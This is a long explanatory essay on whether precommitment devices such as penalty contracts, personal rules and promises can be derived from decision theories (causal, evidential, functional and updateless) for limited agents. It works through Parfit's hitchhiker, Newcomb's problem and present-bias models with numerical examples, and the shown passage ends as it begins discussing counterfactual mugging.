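# Can the precommitment devices people use be derived from a decision theory for limited agents?

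## What precommitment is and what it would mean to derive it

Precommitment is acting now to make it more likely that one will later choose what one now prefers. People precommit when they cut up a credit card, sign a contract with a penalty clause, or give their word in front of witnesses. Economists and philosophers have studied the practice since the 1950s and still disagree about whether a fully rational person would have any use for it.

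Much of the philosophical argument uses a thought experiment called Parfit's hitchhiker. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce the deal after they arrive. For the agent, being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

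Suppose the agent says she will pay, and knows whether this is true. If she is sure to pay, the driver believes her with probability 0.99 and she loses $1,000; otherwise he wrongly thinks she is lying and drives off, and she loses $1,000,000. Her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If she is sure not to pay, she loses $1,000,000 with probability 0.99 and otherwise nothing, so her expected loss is $990,000. The difference is $979,010, so a device that bound her to pay would be worth up to that much to an agent who would otherwise keep the money. The difference is still $199,400 if the driver is only 60% accurate, and paying has the lower expected loss as long as he does very slightly better than chance.

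Once the agent is in the city, though, she has already been rescued, so paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. If she can foresee in the desert that she will think it over in the city and keep the money, she cannot honestly say that she will pay.

The original case, in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), has no odds or sums and a milder penalty. A man who cannot lie convincingly spends a night stranded beside his broken-down car. Parfit argues that the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding to would be better for him. The man knows that he never does what is worse for himself, so he knows that he would break the promise, and he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

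The same problem can arise when only one person is involved. Someone resolves on Sunday evening to go running at six the next morning, and at six she turns over and goes back to sleep. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Contracts*, analyse a similar case. Rachel is about to start a ten-mile training run and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks it. Before setting out she thinks running is worth it, but on the road she will think it isn't, and without the contract she would walk.

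In both cases, the agent ranks the same act differently at the earlier and later times. In the desert, the hitchhiker far prefers the future in which she pays, but once she is in the city, paying only leaves her $1,000 worse off. The runner thinks on Sunday that the run is worth the effort, but no longer thinks so on Monday. These reversals have different causes. The hitchhiker wants the same things throughout, but in the city she can no longer affect whether she is rescued. The runner comes to give comfort more weight relative to fitness. A theory might therefore deal with one case but not the other. For example, if the reason to pay is that the driver is predicting whether the hitchhiker will, that doesn't give the runner a reason to run.

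### The kinds of device

Precommitment can change a person's options, their incentives or the person themselves, and an arrangement that does this is called a commitment device. A device is hard if breaking it costs money or is impossible, as with a savings account that forfeits interest when the saver misses a monthly instalment. It is soft if the only penalty is psychological or social, as with a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Both examples come from Bryan and colleagues, who treat the distinction as a matter of degree.

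The devices people use fall roughly into six kinds:

- Removed options: a drinker keeps no alcohol in the house.
- Penalties: Rachel stands to lose $1,000 if she walks.
- Choices settled in advance: a shopper decides at home to go and buy soap, and does not reopen the question at every corner.
- Personal rules: someone never drinks on weekdays, a policy for a whole class of her own choices that nobody else enforces.
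- Promises: the hitchhiker gives the driver her word.
- Reputation: a union that bargains with many employers makes any retreat public, so that giving way to one would weaken it with the rest.

It is easy to see how removing an option or adding a penalty works, because it changes the options or payoffs in the later choice. Personal rules and private resolutions are more puzzling. Someone who has resolved not to drink on weekdays can still pour a drink on Tuesday, and it tastes the same. Whatever holds her back has to come from her own attitude to the rule, and theories differ widely about what that attitude could be.

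Bryan and colleagues restrict the term "commitment device" to arrangements that people aim at themselves. An opera season ticket counts if its buyer wants to hold herself to a plan of becoming more cultured, but not if she wants to stop her husband going to a football game. That definition would exclude the hitchhiker's device, which is meant to influence the driver. This report uses a wider definition that includes both kinds of device, because whether one theory can cover both is part of the question. The narrower definition is still useful for showing that the terms of an arrangement seldom determine its purpose. A loan commits the borrower to regular payments and also gives her cash today, so it is a way of forcing herself to save only if that is her motive.

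### Two separate beginnings

The idea entered economics twice in the mid-1950s, once through work on bargaining. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to persuade the seller that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so is not enough. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then buying at $17,000 would leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. He really would refuse that price, so a seller who would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all has to accept. Schelling's general claim was that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that the thought had come to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory.

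The other source, Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), considers a consumer who faces no adversary. He draws up the best spending plan he can but later no longer wants to follow it, although nothing unexpected has happened. If he foresees this, he can rule out some of his future options or arrange a penalty for his future self. If he can't do either, he can choose the best plan that he will actually carry out. Strotz saw precommitment as common in everyday life. His examples include Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to take his salary over twelve months rather than nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

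The two lines met some twenty years later. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) reports that in 1975 the psychologist George Ainslie observed that the case for binding oneself against impulse had the same form as Schelling's account of bargaining between people. The following year, Schelling joined a scientific committee on substance abuse, where he recast self-control as a contest between two selves in one person.

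### Four theories of choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act that causes the best expected results from here on. In the city, paying the driver causes the loss of $1,000 and nothing else, so a CDT agent keeps the money. In the desert, the same agent would accept a device that forced her to pay, because accepting it would cause the driver to rescue her.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It usually agrees with CDT, but the two disagree in the standard case of Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box, which visibly holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. EDT favours taking only the closed box, because the expected takings are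 $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. CDT favours taking both, because the act cannot change what the predictor has already done. EDT does not help the hitchhiker, however, because in the city she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that would be best, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. They compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. When an FDT agent in the city considers keeping the money, she takes into account that if she kept it, the driver would probably have foreseen this and left her behind. So she pays without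 needing a device to make her do it.

Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before one had one's present information. A policy fixes in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. Before the driver decides, "pay if I reach the city" is worth $979,010 more than "keep the money if I reach the city." An updateless agent still follows the better policy after learning that she has arrived. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a formulation of FDT that also ranks whole policies, though they say it makes no difference to the cases in their paper.

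### Agents with limits

Unlike the agents in these theories, human beings have trouble both working out what to do and doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that suits the information and computing power that organisms actually have. In an example from a textbook chapter, also called *Bounded Rationality*, hardly anyone offered £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds would say "181 and 457", although saying it is easy and the answer follows from arithmetic that everyone accepts. People also forget what they knew last week, and overlook options that they would prefer if they thought of them. The same chapter treats plans and intentions partly as a remedy, because once the shopper has decided to go, she can stop calculating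 unless something surprising happens.

A bounded agent, as meant here, has limited time, memory, foresight and self-control. The first three are limits on knowledge and thought. Limited self-control, which also matters for precommitment, is a separate failing, since a person can work out the ideal choice correctly and then not make it.

Such limits change the hitchhiker's expected loss. Suppose she means to pay but has only a 90% chance of going through with it, and the driver predicts the act itself with 99% accuracy. Her expected loss is then 0.9 × $10,990 + 0.1 × $990,000 = $108,891, and a device that made payment certain would be worth $97,901 to her, even if she accepts every argument for FDT. Limited self-knowledge also matters because a lie detector detects what a speaker believes, so a woman who sincerely but wrongly expects to pay would pass the test, get her lift and keep the money.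 Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such agents by assuming that theirs can foresee what they will do. They also grant that nobody could solve their equations for a realistic model of the world, and say they expect limited versions of the agents to have similar strengths and weaknesses relative to one another. That may be right, but it is only an expectation, and the people who sign penalty contracts are limited agents of this kind.

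### What "derive" could mean

The question of whether human precommitment devices follow from a decision theory can be read as three different questions, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

A theory might recommend adopting the device, as Strotz's does for a rational person who foresees that he will abandon his plan and can easily bind himself to it. This leaves open whether the later act is rational. Parfit considers the view that each person should do whatever is best for himself. On this view, the stranded man should make himself trustworthy if he can, but he acts irrationally when he keeps his promise to his own disadvantage. Parfit denies that this makes the theory fail on its own terms, because the theory does not recommend that the man remain someone who always does what is best for himself.

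A theory might also reach the device's outcome without the device. Proponents of FDT claim that it does this. This would be an odd sort of derivation, since it would make the device redundant. If everyone could choose as an FDT agent does, the hitchhiker would have no reason to sign a binding contract. An explanation of why people do sign them would have to start with the ways people fail to choose as an FDT agent does.

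Finally, a theory might explain why a device works and predict when it fails. Rachel's contract keeps her running only if, on the road, the benefit she sees in running plus the $1,000 she would save exceeds the cost she feels. If her legs hurt more than that, she walks and loses the money as well. If she misjudged the pain before she set out, the contract could make her run and still leave her worse off. Schelling's house buyer faces a different risk, because the seller can find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The device therefore works only while that person is hard to reach or unwilling to deal.

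The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative theories, which set the standard for a good decision, from prescriptive theories, which advise agents with particular abilities, and descriptive theories, which predict what people do. The distinction fits the three questions fairly well. Showing that an ideal agent would pay the driver answers a normative question. Whether a given person should sign a contract is a prescriptive question, and the answer depends on facts about her, including how often she has kept such resolutions before.

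There are five competing views on how to derive precommitment. The first is that ordinary decision theory already recommends binding oneself, because an agent who foresees that she will give too much weight to whatever is immediate has reason to restrict her later choices. The second is that an ideal agent acts as if she were already committed, and devices are for people who cannot do this. The third is that plans and resolutions can bind without outside help, because having adopted a plan is itself a reason to carry it out. The fourth is that self-control is a bargain with one's later choices, in which giving in today makes giving in tomorrow more likely. The fifth is that reputation and character bind people, who keep their word because others are watching or because they have become the kind of people who keep it.

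## The view that ordinary decision theory already recommends binding oneself

A woman who expects to sleep through her run can prepare for that, just as she would take an umbrella if she expected rain. She compares what will happen if she buys a commitment device with what will happen if she doesn't, and buys it when the difference is worth more than the price. This is textbook expected-value reasoning with a forecast of her own later choices, which she treats as things her present act can influence. If this is enough to explain penalty contracts and locked savings, they require no new theory of choice.

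### Planning around one's later selves

Strotz worked out when people will depart from their earlier plans. Suppose a person is planning to drink champagne next 26 September. If he values it highly because that is his birthday, its weight stays the same all year. If he gives it little weight because it is months away, the weight grows as the day approaches. Only discounting by distance can upset a plan, and Strotz proved that a person who keeps reconsidering will still confirm his earlier plans if he discounts at a constant rate, so that each further year of delay shrinks a pleasure by the same proportion. In 1956 such a person divides his spending between 1957 and 1958 exactly as he will want to divide it in 1957. With any other pattern of discounting by distance, he can expect to revise his plans.

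Strotz saw nothing irrational in revising the plan. He thought it would be irrational to obey a plan merely because it used to be the best one, but rational today to make tomorrow's self obey today's plan. He compared the person to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate and one brother dies each year, the eldest first. The eldest may prudently set up an irrevocable trust because he knows that his successor will have different favourites, and the successor may have good reason to try to break it.

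Someone who cannot bind herself can still reason backwards. She works out what she will do at the last choice, takes that as fixed, and then considers the choice before it. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, use a task that gets more costly with delay. Suppose it costs 1 on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and that any cost feels twice as large on the day itself. On Friday, doing the task at once will feel like 3, so she will leave it until Saturday. A naive agent expects to keep her plans. On Thursday she compares a felt cost of 2 with 1.5 on Friday and decides to wait, but on Friday she puts the task off again and does it on Saturday at a cost of 2.25. A sophisticated agent, who predicts her later choices correctly, knows on Thursday that she won't do the task on Friday. She compares 2 now with 2.25 on Saturday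 and does the task on Thursday, at a true cost of 1.

In that case foresight makes a device unnecessary. If Friday is the deadline, foresight is not enough, because on Thursday the sophisticated agent also prefers a cost of 1.5 tomorrow to a felt cost of 2 today. She would have to bind herself on Wednesday, when both costs are still in the future and she prefers the smaller one. A device that forced her to work on Thursday would save her 0.5, so on Wednesday she would pay up to 0.25 for it, since an immediate payment also feels twice as large.

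### Binding oneself to move other people

The same reasoning covers devices meant to influence other people. Schelling discusses threats that a person would not want to carry out, such as calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Striking would gain the union nothing, but if it expects the threat to win the few cents, it has reason to bind itself to strike beforehand. Promises work similarly. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges. The right looks like a burden once a suit arrives, but nobody would lend money to a corporation without it.

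People who want to bind themselves may lack the means. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding. One desperate remedy is for the prisoner to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him into silence. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to commit themselves. He thought that who can do so, and how reliably, depends mostly on institutions.

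Perfect commitment devices would create their own difficulties. Schelling describes a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first bargainer to attach them to an offer wins. But if the two are negotiating by post, both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Each person's reason to commit depends on whether the other has already done so, and the chance of a deadlock can discourage both from committing.

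### Present bias in numbers

Economists usually model the sleeper's problem with two numbers, beta and delta. In *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015), a pleasure or pain felt now counts in full, and one that comes x periods later counts beta × delta^x as much. Delta is ordinary discounting at a constant rate. Beta, when it is below 1, is present bias, a single extra reduction for everything that isn't immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that delta alone is not enough. Someone who discounts at a constant rate and cares 1% more about today than tomorrow would give a day one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026, but hardly anyone cares forty times more about today than about a day next year.

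Suppose exercise gives a person 6 units of discomfort on the day and 8 units of benefit the day after, with beta at 0.7 and delta at 1. The day before, both are in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = +1.4. On the day, it is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and she stays at home. A fine for skipping gets her to exercise if she would feel it immediately and it exceeds 0.4. With a fine of 0.5, she exercises and never pays it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that people usually feel a money payment later, as things they can no longer buy. A fine felt the day after would have to exceed 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57.

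The result depends on how well she knows herself. If she thinks her beta is 0.8, she forecasts that exercise will be worth 0.8 × 8 − 6 = +0.4 on the day, so she expects to go and buys no device, but then stays at home. If she thinks her beta is 0.74, she forecasts −0.08 and concludes that she needs a device, but that a fine of 0.1 will be enough. On the day the true figure is −0.4, so she skips anyway and pays the fine. This leaves her worse off than if she had bought no device, and worse off than if she had held the less accurate belief that her beta was 0.8.

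Someone who complies never pays the fine, but she should not make it enormous, because she may be unable to comply. If there is a 10% chance that an injury will keep her at home, a fine of f costs her 0.1f on average, against an average gain from exercising of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Any fine between 0.4 and 18 still leaves her better off. In this example, an agent who suspects that she underrates her bias should set the fine well above the amount she thinks she needs, because raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds only 0.09 to the expected cost of an injury. This advice would be worse for someone whose circumstances changed often.

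Whether the device improves her life depends on the standard. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour judging by long-run utility, which means setting beta to 1, so that exercise is worth +2. The agent herself doesn't use that standard. Offered 1 unit of pleasure today in return for 1.3 units of sacrifice tomorrow, she values the deal at 1 − 0.7 × 1.3 = +0.09 and accepts, even if the lender ensures she cannot default. Strotz noticed that such debts are also precommitments, and that they can sacrifice the future to the present. Ordinary decision theory recommends whatever binding suits the person when she signs. Strotz trusted people's judgement most when they were dividing resources among dates that were all some way off.

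### Which devices repair planning

The exercise example has only one choice. Kleinberg and colleagues wanted results for any task with many steps, so they represent a task as a graph. Each point is a situation, each arrow is a step with a loss or a reward, and the agent picks a route from start to finish. The agent multiplies the next step's loss or reward by b, where b = 1/beta, so b = 2 corresponds to beta = 0.5.

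Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when steps have only costs, a sophisticated agent with bias factor b incurs at most b times the lowest possible cost, however long the task. A naive agent's cost can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and so can that of a partially naive agent who underestimates her bias even slightly. As with the fine, overestimating the bias is safer, because an agent who believes her factor is some larger b′ incurs at most b′ times the minimum cost.

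With rewards, the ranking reverses, and a sophisticated agent can do worse than a naive one. Suppose b = 2, so an immediate reward feels twice as large as a later one, and an agent can stop at any of five stages to collect 1, 1.9, 3.61, 6.86 or 13.03. At the fourth stage, 6.86 feels like 13.72, so she would take it rather than wait for 13.03. A sophisticated agent foresees this at the third stage, where taking 3.61 immediately feels better than getting 6.86 later. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so she takes 1 at the start. A naive agent expects to wait for 13.03 but gives in at the fourth stage and collects 6.86. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that naive agents always get at least 1/b of the best reward, while the sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as stages are added.

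They then allowed the sophisticated agent to alter the task before starting, in one of three ways.

- **Paying now to raise a later reward.** In the five-stage case, adding 0.69 to the last reward makes it just worth waiting for at the fourth stage, and the whole chain of early stopping disappears. Other graphs still leave an exponential loss. The rewards in the graph that proves this grow from stage to stage only if b is above about 2.6 (beta below about 0.38), so the proof concerns heavily biased agents.
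- **Adding bypasses.** A direct step from the start to the last stage, with no reward of its own, lets her skip the temptations. Bypasses guarantee at least 1/(bn) of the best possible reward, where n is the number of points in the graph. In some tasks they do not help at all.
- **Deleting options.** Removing the chance to stop at the fourth stage is enough to get her to 13.03. In general, for any k above 2, removing at most a fraction 2/k of the arrows can secure at least n^−k of the best reward.

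Deletion is the closest of these to a deadline or a locked account, and its guarantee replaces an exponential loss with a polynomial one. That is a large improvement for very long tasks but may be none for short ones. With k = 4, which allows half the arrows to be deleted, the guarantee for a ten-point graph is one part in 10,000. In a ten-point version of the stopping problem with b = 2, the unaided agent loses a factor of less than 300. These worst-case results show that a good alteration exists for someone who can survey the whole task, which a person choosing a savings account cannot do.

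Larger incentives can also backfire. In one of their graphs, again with b = 2, the sophisticated agent finishes if the prize at the end is 9 or 11 but refuses to start if it is 10. With a prize of 10, her later self would be willing to put off a cost and incur a larger one at the end. Her earlier self foresees this and refuses to start.

### Several discount rates in one brain

These models take present bias as given. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) complained that economists writing on precommitment, including Strotz, had not dealt directly with self-control. To explain this bias, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) later suggested in *Don't Let Me Do That!* that the brain runs several valuation processes in parallel, each discounting at its own constant rate, and that the mixture produces the changes of mind.

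Suppose a person has two valuation processes, one that keeps 30% of a reward's value for each day of delay and one that keeps 90%, and she acts on the average. She can have 6 units at once or 10 units three days later. The 6 is always worth more under the first process and the 10 is always worth more under the second, so neither ranking ever changes. When the 6 is available immediately, the average values are 6 for the 6 and 3.78 for the 10, so she takes the 6. Five days earlier, the averages are 1.78 and 2.15, so she prefers the 10 and has reason to remove the option of taking the 6. At that distance, both rewards have almost no value under the first process, so the second determines which average is higher.

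Kurth-Nelson and Redish compared four computer models that learn the value of situations from experience, and only the one built from parallel processes produced precommitment. In their simulations, the most impulsive agents preferred precommitment most strongly, provided that enough time separated the binding from the temptation, while patient agents showed little preference for it. Agents with almost the same measured discount rate could behave quite differently, because precommitment depended on how they valued very distant rewards. That makes the theory hard to apply to a particular person, and simulations cannot establish that human brains work this way.

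The model also gives reason to question how much reasoning precommitment requires. A deliberating system may foresee what a more impulsive system will do and remove its options, much as Strotz's rational planner would. Alternatively, a creature may learn by reward to take the path on which temptation never appears, without knowing why. Animals have precommitted in experiments, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that nobody yet knows how much the behaviour depends on insight. If it often needs none, the theory might explain some devices without describing how people come to adopt them. Gul and Pesendorfer fit the same experimental choices with preferences that are consistent over time, so even the assumption that preferences change is open to dispute.

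### What the theory takes for granted

The theory recommends a device only if the agent foresees the lapse, a device is available, and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Strotz thought the drawbacks explained why people do not bind themselves more often. People are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, and the same people make sacrifices both to remove options and to keep them open.

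People's use of commitment devices is also weak evidence of foresight. Someone who keeps buying small packets of snacks when large ones are cheaper may be rationing herself, but O'Donoghue and Rabin note that she may equally believe, each time, that she won't want much. A naive saver may likewise choose a locked investment because it pays more interest and she expects to leave the money alone. Field evidence is needed to determine whether people who buy devices benefit from them.

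The availability of binding devices causes more trouble for the theory, as the hitchhiker case shows. A CDT agent in the desert would accept a device that forced her to pay, but deciding to pay is not such a device. At the cash machine she still has to choose, and CDT does not require her to follow her earlier decision. Locking a phone in a safe with a timer is different, because it removes tomorrow's choice. Defenders of CDT sometimes say that it needs no replacement because the agent can simply precommit to paying, but she can do so only if she has a device that removes the choice.

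The defenders can reply that people often carry out a decision without reopening it, like the shopper on her way to buy soap, and can get better at this with practice. If people are poor at precommitting, perhaps the fault lies with them and not with CDT. This is a fair point about ideal agents, but it doesn't help someone who needs advice she can act on. It also doesn't explain why the hitchhiker pays. CDT can recommend that she train a habit of paying in advance, but if she pays because she thinks her decision gives her a reason to, she is no longer following CDT.

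A further limit is that the agent must think of the problem in time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who could bind herself before the prediction would pay up to $979,000 for a device that made her take only the closed box. A minute after the prediction, the same device would only cost her the $1,000 in the other box, so she would refuse it even if it were free. She could avoid this limit with a blanket commitment to act, in every problem, as she would have wished to be committed to act. But an agent who could follow that policy without any device would behave much like an updateless one, so calling it CDT would do little to settle whether ordinary decision theory is enough.

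### Whether one may plan around one's own lapse

Citing one's own future choices as facts beyond one's control also seems suspect. White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* describes a friend who has come into money and says he will probably gamble it away. He agrees that he shouldn't, but says he is only predicting. Yet relying on such a prediction sometimes seems responsible. You ought to ring your mother on Mother's Day and be kind, but experience suggests that you will say something cruel if you call. White thinks it may be right to send an email instead.

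The philosopher Berislav Marušić objects that this is evasion, because when an act is up to you, you should decide whether to do it, not consult the evidence about whether you will. White replies that the prediction is about what a decision made now can achieve. You may doubt that today's resolution will survive the phone call and still accept that whatever you say will be your own doing. This reply seems right, and if it were wrong, nobody could buy a commitment device in good faith. The older argument that it is pointless to predict the choice you are now making doesn't apply here, because the cruel remark would be a later choice.

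White objects to expected-value reasoning when it gives people a convenient reason to lapse. For example, Pierre knows a friend's secret and is bad at keeping secrets. He reasons that since he will betray her eventually, he may as well do it today and enjoy the laugh. Similarly, a man whose doctor has put him on a diet expects to break it, so he eats the pizza. If their forecasts are correct, an expected-value calculation may well favour what they do.

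White's remedy is to restrict which reasons may support a second-best act. Sparing your mother's feelings is a reason to send the email rather than make a cruel call, and it counts because a kind call would spare them just as well. The laugh is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now rather than later for nothing, but it doesn't count because loyalty would outweigh it if he were going to stay loyal. White accepts that this restriction can lead to a worse result: if Pierre keeps the secret today and betrays his friend next month anyway, he won't even have got his laugh. Anyone who thinks rational choice is only about expected results will therefore reject the restriction.

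Most devices pass the test easily. A fine for skipping exercise, for example, serves the same end as the exercise. White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably relapse and would then save $10. Her thrift doesn't conflict with quitting, so the restriction allows it, though it seems half-hearted. Ordinary reasoning may be enough to correct her. If throwing the packet away raises her chance of success by one percentage point, it is worth doing as long as quitting is worth more than $1,000 to her.

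The disagreement matters more for people who have no precommitment device and fall back on consistent planning. In the five-stage problem, the sophisticated agent takes 1 at the start because she expects to give way later. If she could trust herself to wait, the final 13.03 would outweigh the pleasure of having 1 at once, so White's restriction would rule out that pleasure as a reason. She would then go on to the fourth stage and collect 6.86, as the naive agent does, even though she had predicted her lapse correctly.

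## The view that an ideal agent acts as if already committed

Commitment devices usually cost something, and the buyer has to foresee the problem. Some decision theorists think that an ideal agent does not need them. They argue that if she would gladly have bound herself to pay the driver, she should pay him even without being bound. A driver who can predict what she will do will then treat her as if she had signed a contract.

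### The argument from precommitment

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that agents who follow CDT or EDT would bind themselves to pay if they had the chance. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. The driver cares whether he will be paid, not whether the payment results from a contract or from the agent's way of thinking. Devices then look like a poor substitute for that way of thinking, because they take foresight and often money, and the agent has to arrange a new one for each problem. Yudkowsky calls the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which sketches a forerunner of FDT.

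Critics deny that an agent who should bind itself should also act as if already bound, because only the binding causes the driver to help. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their argument rests on a further one, that agents who act this way get more of what they want. They also expect a correct theory to recommend its own use, whereas CDT recommends against its own use for future problems. Some causal decision theorists accept this and don't consider it a flaw. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) maintains that taking both boxes is right in the standard Newcomb problem, though it calls FDT "an interesting alternative".

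Agents who pay get better results, which is a good reason to want to be one. Defenders of CDT accept this, but it does not follow that each payment is rational when the time comes. That conclusion also requires FDT's account of what an agent should compare when she decides.

### What the agent works out in the city

A CDT agent at the cash machine keeps the money because she takes her safe arrival as given. An FDT agent uses the same observation to identify the question she faces, which is what her decision procedure outputs when she finds herself in the city. She supposes that the output is "pay" and works out what depends on it, including the driver's forecast. On that supposition, he would probably have rescued her. If she instead supposes that the output is "keep the money", he would probably have driven off. The expected losses are therefore the same as they were in the desert, so she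 pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the first box. The agent sees that both are full. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

The FDT agent asks what her procedure should output when she sees two full boxes. If it outputs "leave the $1,000", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and she gets $1,000,000, and a 1% chance that she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. The expected total is $990,010. If it outputs "take both", there is a 1% chance that the predictor erred and she gets $1,001,000, and a 99% chance that she gets only $1,000. The expected total is $11,000. The first total is higher, so she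 leaves the $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this problem has the same structure as the hitchhiker's. In each, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if they foresee that the agent will then give up $1,000, and the better policy is ahead by $979,010. Yet many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the visible cash distracts people in one case, while in the other they recoil from betraying a rescuer, and they put little trust in intuitions that shift with the framing. One could reply that the moral difference is real, because the hitchhiker gave her word and nobody promised the predictor anything. But someone who pays only for that reason has a moral reason to pay and still lacks one from decision theory.

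It is odd to look at a full box and reason about a world in which it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a CDT agent also imagines something nearly impossible, since she supposes that her act could change while an excellent prediction of it stayed the same. An EDT agent also behaves strangely here. She would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full, because she expects the sight of the money to make her worse off.

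### Which part of the theory replaces the device

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates two ideas that FDT combines. It uses causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Its graphs include one point for the agent's act and another for her decision rule, which determines what she would do given each possible observation. A good predictor responds to the rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the prediction.

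In this notation, a CDT agent picks the act with the highest value of

E[U | do(act), observations].

Here U is how well things turn out for her, and "do" means that she considers setting the act directly, without treating it as evidence about its causes. An FDT agent picks the rule with the highest value of

E[U | do(rule)].

The formula no longer contains her observations, which makes the choice updateless. FDT also uses a broader notion of dependence, in which changing the rule changes the output of every copy of the same procedure.

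The second idea matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Two agents who reason identically sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Combining the two ideas in every possible way gives six theories, which MacDermott and colleagues compare on three problems:

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
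|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

With transparent boxes, an agent leaves the $1,000 under all three updateless theories and takes it under all three updating theories. Updateless choice therefore has the same effect as a commitment device, even when the agent keeps CDT's ordinary view of causation. She has to choose a rule and also stop taking her observations as given. If she chooses a rule but still assumes that the other box is full, she takes both boxes.

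Whether the twins cooperate or defect depends on whether they use the broader notion of dependence. A device would not help a CDT agent in this case. She could bind herself to cooperate, but if her twin could not see this, she would expect only to lose $1,000 by doing so.

### The missing account of counterfactuals

The most serious technical objection to FDT is that it requires an agent to work out what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, and nobody can say in general how to do this. If the procedure in fact outputs "pay", supposing that it outputs "keep the money" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and it is unclear what else would then be different. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. Their formula works only if someone supplies a correct graph of what depends on what, and MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody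 knows, even in principle, how an agent could discover such a graph by observation and experiment.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that people have some ability to notice when others are predicting them. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that the difficulty is general, because a deterministic agent will take exactly one act, and any theory that compares her options needs an account of what would have happened if she had taken another. This is true, but it shows only that other theories share FDT's difficulty.

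A better reply, based on the table, is that updateless CDT also leaves the $1,000 and needs only ordinary causal knowledge. One could in principle get that knowledge by assigning decision rules to agents at random and recording how they fared. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT, which needs only correlations, is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The objection therefore damages FDT as a complete theory much more than it damages the claim that an ideal agent acts as if already committed.

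Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have tried to get FDT's results by replacing its view of counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such agents can cooperate with their twins without reasoning about impossible outputs. But they reason as EDT does, and an EDT agent who knows she has reached the city keeps the money, so this approach doesn't solve the hitchhiker's problem.

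### When there was no chance to bind oneself

An updateless agent can also act as if committed when nobody could have made the commitment in time. In counterfactual mugging, the standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, he gives the agent $10,000 if he predicts that she would have paid him $100 on tails. On tails, he asks her for the $100. She first hears of the game when he tells her that the coin has landed tails.

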